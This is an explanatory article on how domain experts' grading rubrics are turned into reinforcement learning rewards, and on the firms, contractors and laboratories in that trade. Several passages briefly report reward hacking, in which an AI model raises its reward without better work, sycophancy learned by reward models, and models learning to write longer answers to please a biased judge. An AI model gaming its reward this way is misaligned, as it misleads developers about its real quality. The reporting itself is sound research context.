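# Paying domain experts to write grading rubrics for reinforcement learning

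## How an expert's checklist becomes a training reward

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted pass-or-fail checks, called criteria, written for one task. The model in training attempts the task, and a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria the attempt meets. A formula combines these verdicts into a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the first model to increase it. Since 2025, AI laboratories have paid physicians, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write such tasks and rubrics, mostly through contractor firms.

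Scale AI, one of those firms, published *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,100 legal and financial tasks written by 182 professionals. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would really ask, and a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each, 19,356 criteria in all. *PRBench* tests finished models, but the same kind of rubric can also supply a training reward.

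How an expert's rubric becomes a reward in reinforcement learning partly determines whether laboratories can buy better models by paying for rubrics as steadily as they buy computing power.

### What a program can grade

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that its parameters determine. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters. The model attempts the same question several times, and the attempts differ because the draws are random. Each attempt receives a reward, and an update then makes the tokens in the better attempts slightly more probable and those in the worse attempts slightly less. The model doesn't need a correct answer to copy, but it must sometimes produce a better attempt for the update to reinforce.

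A verifiable reward is one that a program computes, and the best-known public demonstration of training with such rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The researchers ran 10,400 training steps, and at each step they drew 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That makes more than five million attempts, too many for human graders to mark, so programs marked them. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran each attempt against test cases. The model's accuracy on a set of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

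A program cannot grade a legal memo by matching it against a reference answer. Two good memos on the same question may hardly share a sentence, and a program that searches for a statute's number cannot tell whether the memo applies the statute properly to the facts. Checking the conclusion is not enough either, because a memo can reach the right result for a bad reason. Scale AI gives an example from West Virginia tax law. A company that counts stock for retailers argued that its service was exempt from sales tax as "electronic data processing", and the court ruled against it. A program could check that the model named the winner. But one criterion in Scale AI's rubric for the case is that the analysis explains that the true object of the service was counting goods and not processing data, and a program could not check that.

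An earlier way around this was the reward model, which is trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. DeepSeek trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers for general requests. But its researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because they found more training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the work does not improve. It is also hard to know what a reward model has learned. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up behaviour, such as sycophancy, that their makers do not fully understand.

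A rubric states the grading standard in plain language, so anyone can read and dispute it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the term to educational measurement and borrows from it a distinction between three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions. The rubrics discussed here are mostly atomic. A language model can often reliably answer a yes-or-no question about one small fact, even where it would struggle to judge the quality of a whole memo.

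### From verdicts to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, another Scale AI paper, set out the basic formula. A rubric has k criteria. Criterion j carries a weight wⱼ, and the judge returns cⱼ = 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the attempt has earned:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

An attempt that meets every criterion scores 1 and an attempt that meets none scores 0. The researchers sorted the criteria into four categories and gave each a fixed weight: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes. The researchers worded them so that avoiding the mistake earns the credit ("The response avoids misinformation"), which keeps every weight positive.

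A verifiable reward uses the same formula with one criterion. With k = 1 and w₁ = 1, a program checks whether the answer matches the known one, and r is 1 or 0, as in DeepSeek's mathematics training. Rubrics therefore extend the older method, and one rubric can combine the two. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a single rubric can include both criteria that a program checks using a value in the answer and fuzzier ones for which a model decides how much credit to give.

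A medical case from Gunjal and colleagues illustrates the arithmetic. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit (a measure of how far the blood is out of balance) of −40, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 and gives 780 milliequivalents, the dosing unit, but the reference answer (the model solution from which the criteria come) recommends about 150 at first because correcting too fast is dangerous. The table shows one criterion of each category from that rubric, slightly reworded, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Attempts A to D are invented.

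| Category | Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Important | Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Optional | Notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pitfall | Does not omit the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
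| Weight earned, of 2.9 | | | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Reward | | | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Advantage under GRPO | | | −0.53 | +0.53 | +1.31 | −1.31 |

A and B each meet three of the four criteria, so a plain count would rank them equal. With weights, B scores higher because it left out only a remark labeled Optional, while A left out the working, which is labeled Important.

### How the comparison moves the model

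The last row of the table comes from GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, the training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and that Gunjal and colleagues also used. Is 0.90 a good reward? That depends on how hard the task is, so GRPO compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the attempt's advantage. The four rewards above average 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so B stands about half a standard deviation above the group and A the same distance below. (An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model about as large as the first to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the average.)

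The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap on how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the step small. If A and B were the only attempts in the group, their advantages would be exactly −1 and +1, and the model would move toward answers like B, which shows its working.

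The update does not identify the working as the reason for B's score. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so B's opening sentence gets the same weight in the update as its calculation. The model learns to show its working only over many groups, because attempts that show it earn more reward on average than attempts that do not. Surge AI, another expert-data firm, has described the benefit of rubrics as targeted feedback about which parts of a task went wrong. A person can get that feedback by reading the verdicts, but the algorithm receives only one number per attempt. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) therefore formalizes the method as reinforcement learning on a single scalar with readable parts.

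GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, so shifting or stretching all the rewards in a group alike has no effect. Dividing by the total weight of 2.9 therefore changes nothing within a single task. In theory, it also doesn't matter whether an attempt gains 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall or loses 0.9 for falling into it, because the gap between the careful and careless attempts is the same. The two schemes stop being equivalent if a developer raises negative totals to zero, as *PRBench*, whose weights run from −10 to +10, does with average scores. Doing this to each reward would give two attempts with negative totals the same reward, even if one was worse.

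Partial credit matters because, as *RePO* (2025) points out, when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often when hard tasks are graded all-or-nothing. Under such a rule, A, B and D would all score zero, and a group without C would yield no signal. Surge AI reports that on a set of long tasks for AI agents, switching from pass-or-fail grading to credit for each criterion raised the share of training tasks that gave any signal from 16.8% to 82.7%. Surge AI sells such criteria, but the arithmetic also implies an increase.

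The attempt in column D never tells the doctor what dose to give, which is the one thing the question asked, but partial credit still earns it 0.66, only 0.10 less than an attempt that recommends the right dose without showing the working. In a rubric with twenty criteria, points for minor strengths can offset a serious fault even more easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce the number of easy points by having a model condense 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones.

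### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues also tried leaving the arithmetic to the judge. In this variant, implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric with its category labels, considers everything together and returns a single mark from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights. In their experiments it did somewhat better than the explicit sum, and Scale AI used it for the West Virginia case. The cost is legibility, since a bare 7 does not reveal which criteria the attempt failed. (Scale AI's legal judge also returned sub-scores for that reason.)

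*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a reason to expect a single overall mark to do worse. It models a judge that compares two attempts and is more likely to choose correctly when the difference between them is large. If the attempts differ in only one of K equally weighted criteria, the difference appears at full size when that criterion is judged alone, but shrinks to 1/K of that size in an overall verdict. The paper's informal analysis suggests that the signal about that criterion then falls to the order of 1/K² of its original strength, or roughly a hundredth with ten criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' result points the other way, probably because real judges do not add up criteria as the model assumes. They may, for example, notice a disastrous omission that a fixed weight of 1.0 undercounts. The two findings also come from different set-ups, so neither refutes the other.

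In the Surge AI paper *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) instead divide criteria into required, bonus and penalty groups. The reward is the fraction of required criteria met, plus a multiple of the fraction of bonus criteria met, minus a multiple of the fraction of penalty criteria violated. They present this as a way to reward extras without punishing their absence. Under GRPO, that distinction mostly disappears because an attempt without the extra falls behind the attempts in its group that have it. For their own instruction-following training, they set both multiples to zero and rewarded the fraction of criteria met.

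The weighted sum remains the usual choice, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) calls it the default while showing a way it can mislead. Some judges return the probability they attach to "yes" instead of a flat 1 or 0. If meeting one criterion raises that score from 0.05 to 0.95 and meeting another raises it only from 0.4 to 0.7, the first adds three times as much to the reward, although the expert gave them equal weight and the judge got both verdicts right.

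### How far to trust the judge

All of this assumes that the verdicts are correct. Akyürek and colleagues tested this by having two experts and several language models grade the same answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini, and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Kappa between the two experts was 0.589.

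By this measure, a good judge agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert would. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, so the experts' judgments are themselves an imperfect standard. The same project found that independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Professionals seem to agree much more about what a good answer should contain than about whether a given answer contains it.

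If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel across the rubric. With 16 equally weighted criteria, the random error in the reward is a quarter of the error on a single criterion. *Rubric-Grounded RL* derives this result and warns that systematic errors do not average out. A judge that always favours long answers will favour them on every criterion, and the model will learn to write longer answers.

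The judge is cheap, at least for small experiments. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a grading toolkit, reports spending about $12 on judging for 50 training steps, with 8 attempts at each task and some seven criteria per task. That is roughly a tenth of a cent per attempt. The economics of the method depend on the professional writing the rubric once and the judge applying it to every attempt the model makes at the task during training.

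### How the professionals write criteria

A criterion has to work for a reader who is not an expert and cannot ask what the author meant. In *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, Outlier's guidance for rubric writers, produced with Scale AI, "The response is concise" becomes "The response is 500 words or fewer", and a criterion that asks for a 2023 Nobel laureate in physics has to list the three names so that the grader need not look them up. Choosing weights also takes judgment. For *PRBench*, the professional first placed each criterion on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then picked a number within that step. Akyürek and colleagues say this order helps make the weights more consistent.

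Mehta and colleagues give the fullest account of how experts write a rubric once they have a task. Before writing any criteria, the expert reads several model responses to the prompt and restates in their own words what the user wants and why. This matters because a request's wording can differ from its purpose. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks how to get the last three characters of each filename in order to extract the file extensions. A rubric based on the literal request would reward code that returns "peg" for a .jpeg file and penalize code that splits the name at the final dot. The mistake is worse in a reward than in a grade, because it recurs at every training step and teaches the model to answer the wording of requests instead of their purpose.

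The standard advice is that each criterion should test one thing, so Outlier would split "identifies the correct answer and explains the reasoning" in two. Mehta and colleagues think rubric writers can take this too far, and aim for the smallest check that is still meaningful. Suppose a writer split the dose criterion in the bicarbonate case into four: gives a figure, uses the right unit, states a period of four hours, and says 150. An answer that recommended 780 would still meet the other three, so the rubric would reward a dangerous answer even though each check is clear.

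The author then tests the criterion by grading a reference response by hand and comparing the result with the judge's. If the two disagree, the author looks for ambiguous wording and rewrites it. Agreement on one response proves little, because a judge that passed everything would also agree with the author on a good response. So the author edits the response until the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

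In one case the criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge failed a poem over the words "his heart". This was literally correct, since both words begin with h, but no reader would have called it a poetic device. The criterion's author changed it to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the judge then agreed with the author on both passes and failures. A style guide would probably not anticipate this problem, so a person has to spend time testing each criterion. In the *ComplexConstraints* training set, 1,000 prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each. A second expert reviewed every task, and a senior reviewer settled disputes.

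Task authors also adjust the difficulty by running strong models on the draft task and revising it until the models succeed only sometimes. This is necessary because GRPO training relies on differences in score between attempts at the same task, and there are none if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Mehta and colleagues report that the trained model improved, including on tests from outside the training set, but they don't identify which of their design decisions produced the gain, so how much each of these steps contributes is unknown.

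### What would make expert labour a scaling input

A scaling input is something a developer can buy more of, at a roughly steady price, with a predictable gain in the model. The standard example is compute, the processor time used in training. Twice as many processor-hours cost roughly twice as much, each additional chip is about as good as the last, and laboratories can use small training runs to forecast the results of larger ones. This lets a company raise billions for a data centre before it has trained the model that will run there.

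For expert labour to work the same way, the price of a finished rubric, including review and calibration, would have to stay about level as orders grew from a thousand to a million. There would also have to be plenty of people able to write rubrics and plenty of tasks worth writing them for. Useful tasks could run short, because a model may learn little from the ten-thousandth contract question that it did not learn from the first thousand. And a laboratory would need to know, before paying, roughly how much doubling the number of rubrics would improve the model.

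Under GRPO, a rubric loses its training value once every attempt meets every criterion, because all the advantages are then zero. This makes a rubric harder to treat as a standard unit than a processor-hour, which keeps its value as the model improves. A laboratory has to buy rubrics that its current model still sometimes fails, and as the model gets better, that means harder tasks from more skilled people. The price that has to hold steady is therefore the price of rubrics for increasingly hard tasks.

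## The firms, the professionals and the laboratories that buy their work

The trade in expert rubrics grew out of much cheaper work. In the early 2010s, researchers assembled large image collections through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earned pennies for labelling pictures of dogs and cats. Scale AI, which started in 2016, did similar work for self-driving cars, with workers drawing boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Vendors often hired people in poor countries for this work, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*.

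### From ratings to rubrics

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, buyers wanted harder work. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with a reward model based on contractors' ratings. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), a history of the trade, names Scale AI and Surge AI as the main suppliers. The data scientist Edwin Chen had started Surge with his own money after years of receiving badly labelled data while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Surge recruited more selectively than Scale and paid better, around $30 an hour. As chatbots improved, rating their answers took more knowledge, such as medical training to judge medical advice.

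Ratings were a crude signal. Even when professionals did the rating, the answers often sounded more expert without becoming reliable. The laboratories also wanted chatbots that could program, and in early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor, then a year-old staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data. After verifiable rewards had improved OpenAI's o1 model and DeepSeek-R1 at mathematics and code, the laboratories tried during 2025 to get similar gains in other fields by paying thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write rubrics.

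People who write rubrics told The Verge that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. People in the data industry said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, about what 500 people work in a year. Review would add to that, but the world has plenty of lawyers and engineers. The difficulty is finding suitable ones quickly, which helps explain why so many suppliers began as recruiters.

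The laboratories kept buying ratings after they began to buy rubrics. Chen says demand for the older kinds of data is still growing and the kinds complement each other. A firm's revenue therefore comes from a mix of rubrics, ratings, model answers, tests and simpler labelling, and the figures below do not separate them.

### The firms

The table compares five expert-data firms. Most figures come from Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors. Surge's valuation comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and Handshake's revenue comes from The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor's figures come from Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). A run rate is the revenue of a recent month or so, scaled up to a year.

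| Firm | What it began as | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Data labelling, 2016 | $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion, implied by Meta's purchase of a stake, June 2025 |
| Surge AI | Data labelling, 2020 | $1.2 billion in 2024 | $25 billion, 2025 |
| Turing | Hiring of software developers, 2018 | Run rate of about $300 million | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |
| Handshake AI | Job site for students, 2014 | Run rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026 | $3.5 billion in 2022, before it sold training data |
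| Mercor | Hiring of engineers overseas, 2023 | Run rate above $2 billion, June 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI laboratory. Other laboratories did not want a supplier part-owned by a competitor to know their models' weaknesses, and OpenAI and Google ended their contracts with Scale. That September, however, Scale's interim chief executive said the company was working with both.

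Scale's rivals benefited immediately. Demand at Handshake, whose job site already gave it access to 20 million students and graduates, tripled overnight. Its AI business grew from 3 people to 150 in five months, and its run rate rose from $5–10 million to $550 million in January 2026 and then to nearly $1 billion.

Investors and industry insiders guess that laboratories spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, and that about five companies accounted for most of that spending. Relying on so few customers can be risky for a data supplier. Appen, an Australian labelling company, once got 80% of its revenue from five technology companies. Its market value fell from $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by late 2025.

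Laboratories also recruit experts directly. News reports in October 2025 described an OpenAI programme for former investment bankers. In China, the large developers run their own recruiting platforms, including Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert. According to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), they pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $15 to $75) for a task that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called on industry experts to take a larger part in such work, including annotation for reinforcement learning. Mercor, an American firm, plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

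### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's finances are the best known of these firms' because reporters have seen documents it showed to investors. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, former high-school debate teammates, founded it in 2023 when they were 19. It initially matched American start-ups with engineers abroad. The first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept about 30%. When engineers it had recruited for Scale AI complained about missing pay, Foody decided to sell directly to the laboratories.

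The investment-research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate was $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million a year later. Foody announced run rates of $500 million in September 2025 and more than $2 billion for June 2026, and Sacra estimates $3 billion by the end of October. Run rates overstate what a fast-growing company has taken in, so actual revenue is a better guide. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

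Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that summarized The Information's report, says Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It puts Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of Mercor's $614 million in revenue over six months is about $410 million, or nearly $16 million a week. That fits with the company's statement in May 2026 that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week, cited by Zhou Yixiao (2026) in *揭秘Mercor* ("Mercor Revealed"), a profile in Chinese.

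Mercor pays out two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its costs grow almost in step with its sales. It expects this to change, with a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. In 2030 it hopes to take in almost $69 billion, with 57% of that from the 2,000 largest American companies and less than a third from model developers. A company raising money has every reason to make such forecasts, and these can only come true if contractors' pay falls to less than half of revenue. Mercor would presumably have to sell more software, tests and simulated workplaces for each hour of a professional's time.

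In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) described the funding as a way to bring the methods developed for laboratories to ordinary companies. Some of the money was used to buy shares from employees, and Mercor has not said how much went into the business. The chipmaker Nvidia, one of the investors, is also an important customer.

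An attack on Mercor in March 2026 showed the risk to laboratories of sharing a supplier. The attackers got into its systems through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source package that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. They claimed to have copied about four terabytes of data, including contractors' identity documents and recorded interviews, and tasks and rubrics that Mercor had produced for several laboratories. A laboratory that pays for a rubric hopes to gain an advantage over its rivals, but anyone with a copy can train on it. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. Most of the other customers evidently kept buying, since Mercor's run rate passed $2 billion three months after the attack.

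### What the professionals earn

Mercor's contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, and other accounts put the figure at about $95. Advertised rates vary much more widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Mercor offered lawyers with at least two years of practice in China $70 to $80 an hour to translate, rewrite and check Chinese legal material. Copywriting started at $45, and a project to tag the contents of Instagram videos paid $21.

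Contractors' income depends on their hours as well as their hourly rates. Mercor said in May 2026 that more than 30,000 contractors were active each week. If they shared $14 million a week, each earned about $470 on average, which is between five and six hours of work at $85 an hour. Most of them, then, either treat it as a side job or get less work than they want.

Whether rubrics can be treated as a scaling input depends partly on the price of expert labour, and the evidence on that price is mixed. Contrary Research put the top rate for Mercor's specialists at $200 an hour in 2025, and a year later some lawyers saw $400 an hour advertised. But top advertised rates aren't averages, and contractors on some large projects say their pay fell.

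### The work

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most under pseudonyms, for a 2026 feature in The Verge and *New York* magazine. One of them, Katya, was a former journalist who had lost marketing work to AI. She had an interview with a Mercor AI called Melvin, signed a contract and installed monitoring software on her computer. She then joined hundreds of people who wrote prompts, ideal answers and checklists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

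Other people review these checklists, or use them to grade chatbot answers. Some write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer in the style of a chatbot's own reasoning. On certain Mercor projects, writers submit each task to a reviewer, who approves it, sends it back or discards it. A laboratory may only want tasks that its model still fails, so the firms ask for "stumpers", which one worker described as much harder to write than they sound. Models can pass advanced physics exams and still recommend a change between train lines that don't connect, so finding a task they fail takes patience and some luck.

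Mercor also offers a more elaborate kind of job, which it calls world-building. A team of bankers, lawyers or consultants plays the staff of an invented company, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, with rubrics for each task. Workers have seen references to a "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many of these invented companies.

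Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands rose, the time allowed for each task shrank and the pay fell. The monitoring software, Insightful, tracks working time to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive, though its published policy requires a person to look at the screenshots and the circumstances first. Some contractors switched the software off and worked unpaid to avoid missing a target and losing their place.

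One retail specialist's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to word a prompt that they couldn't answer, and asked another to make the prompt sound more human. All the firms forbid using chatbots this way, because laboratories are paying for human expertise. Interviews with 30 people cannot show how common the practice is, but anyone on a tight target has the same incentive, and a laboratory that demands more rubrics faster may be getting worse ones.

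The largest dispute over pay began in November 2025, when Mercor ended its Instagram project for Meta. The project had about 5,000 people in its chat workspace. Mercor then invited them to a new project, where they found the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. A Mercor spokesperson called press accounts of this inaccurate, and Foody later said the recruitment and onboarding material had described the original project as temporary.

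In October 2025, workers filed a class action in California that accuses Mercor and OpenAI of misclassifying them as independent contractors, failing to pay overtime and installing intrusive software on their computers. Scale AI and Surge AI face suits in California over unpaid wages, and Surge says the case against it has no merit. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes similar accusations against the outsourcing companies that manage data work. If courts ruled that the contractors were employees, the firms would owe benefits, overtime and payroll tax, and rubrics would cost more to make.

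### Simulated workplaces and real records

A rubric can be used to grade a finished memo, but much professional work consists of operating software. Laboratories therefore also buy reinforcement learning environments, simplified copies of programs such as Salesforce in which a model can click and type until it earns a high score. An environment still needs a way to grade the work done in it. Scale AI's head of engineering recommends checking more than the final result, because a check that an email arrived, for example, would not show whether the model opened the right program and wrote to the right person.

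Such tasks take a lot of work to build. For a set of software-repair tasks that Mercor published with the coding company Cognition in March 2026, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference fix. Mercor bought Sepal AI, which builds environments, in February 2026, and in July it bought Deeptune, a New York start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Some researchers expect environments to replace part of the human feedback that Mercor sells. Mercor maintains that difficult, high-stakes fields such as law will still need experts.

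A weakness of invented companies is that people have to make up their details. A published merger agreement does not show how the analyst dealt with odd figures or revised the financial model, and businesses usually keep private the records that would. Expert-data firms have begun to pay for access. Mercor advertised for start-up founders or technical chiefs who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase", and told TechCrunch that a few had accepted.

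Ordinary businesses can also take part. The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data* describes Robby Hogle, a former investment banker who runs a heating and air-conditioning company with 14 employees in Troy, Michigan. Hogle was already checking financial models for micro1, a smaller expert-data firm. In June, micro1 offered to pay for tasks from the heating business too. Hogle now has different AI models process supplier invoices, fill out credit applications and run the payroll, and sends micro1 a ranking of their speed, efficiency and accuracy. The models are anonymous, so Hogle doesn't know which laboratory will use the results.

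### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI has published examples of expert rubrics for testing models. Its medical benchmark, HealthBench, contains nearly 50,000 criteria. In one case, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the answer earns credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The benchmark shows that OpenAI considers such criteria a sound measure of medical answers, but it doesn't show how much of the training reward for OpenAI's products comes from similar rubrics.

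The laboratories guard the details of their training closely. The estimate of tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per run comes from people who work in the data industry, and the most detailed published experiments, by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI and Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, come from firms that sell rubrics. DeepSeek has published the number of steps, attempts and questions in its training on mathematics and code. A comparable account from a leading laboratory would need to give the number of expert rubrics used to train a model and how much they improved it.

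The laboratories' spending is some evidence that they think the work is worthwhile, since they keep placing larger orders knowing their own results. It is weak evidence about rubrics in particular, because part of the money goes to tests of finished models and part to ratings and labels. A laboratory that fears falling behind may also buy data before it knows what the data is worth.

The professionals usually know the customer only as "the client", and if they learn its name, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows them to describe the work in general terms, such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab".

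## Four views of what expert rubrics can do

Even the laboratories' suppliers often don't know how their customers use what they buy. One founder of a company that builds environments told Epoch AI it would be hard to say whether customers use them for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for a model to imitate. Outsiders therefore argue from what the laboratories buy, the mistakes models still make, and the history of reinforcement learning.

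People who sell expert data say it becomes more valuable as laboratories buy more compute. Researchers who study rubrics expect models to take over writing them. Dwarkesh Patel and Beren Millidge see the purchases themselves as a sign that models learn poorly. David Silver and Richard Sutton think a reward based on human judgment limits a model to what humans can appreciate. These four views overlap, and a person can consistently hold more than one.

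### Expert work gains value as compute grows

The most explicit argument for spending more on each task comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning environments. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that cheap labelling was enough when models were so simple that learning the basics turned them into useful assistants, but that it no longer suffices now that models have learned the basics.

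A month later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the three founders considered how much to spend on a single task (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). A developer with a fixed budget can pay engineers to build a few tasks by hand or use software to generate many. The generated tasks resemble one another, and their rewards carry less information. Whether that matters depends on how much compute the developer uses on each task. During training, the model makes dozens of attempts at a task, the attempts are getting longer, and a laboratory usually reuses the task in several runs. A poor task wastes all of that compute, so Erdil and colleagues argue against saving money on tasks.

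Data and compute are what economists call complements, meaning that the more a developer has of one, the more it gains from the other. The bicarbonate rubric shows why this is plausible. If its author had put the wrong dose in the Essential criterion, training on the rubric would have pushed the model toward that dose, and a larger run would have pushed it further.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that spending on each task will rise in proportion to the compute used on it. In August 2025 they thought paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient, and they expected the figure to rise to a few thousand dollars within a year. They also expected full-time specialists who spend months learning a field to replace cheap contractors and automatic task generation. These specialists would build much larger tasks, such as running a mock online shop or managing a data centre under realistic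 load.

Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that good work is usually hard to measure. In a 2026 talk, published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody called mathematics a rare exception because a model can find out whether its answer was right. A model that has made a slide deck cannot reliably identify what is wrong with it, so someone who is better at the work has to decide what a good deck contains and which of the dozens of possible mistakes matter. As models improve, they need better experts, and Foody expects demand for specialized knowledge to compound.

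Foody also thinks most of the work is still to come. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and the companies within each have their own systems and standards. Laboratories mostly train agents on tasks that take less than ten hours, and Foody wants tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000. Most people tell Foody that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people, while perhaps 1% of the tests for models measure this. Covering all of that would take a very large number of experts. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026.

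As evidence that the method works, Foody described a training run on GLM 4.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. After the model trained on 1,800 Mercor tasks with about $500,000 of compute, its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to a still low 26.6%. It also improved on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and on an older Mercor test without simulated offices, which suggests some transfer. But Mercor, which sells such training tasks, wrote the ones used here and two of the three tests.

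Others who make this case also profit from it. Edwin Chen, who also reports growing demand, sells expert work at Surge AI. Erdil and colleagues ended their essay with a job advertisement for software engineers. In August 2026 Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

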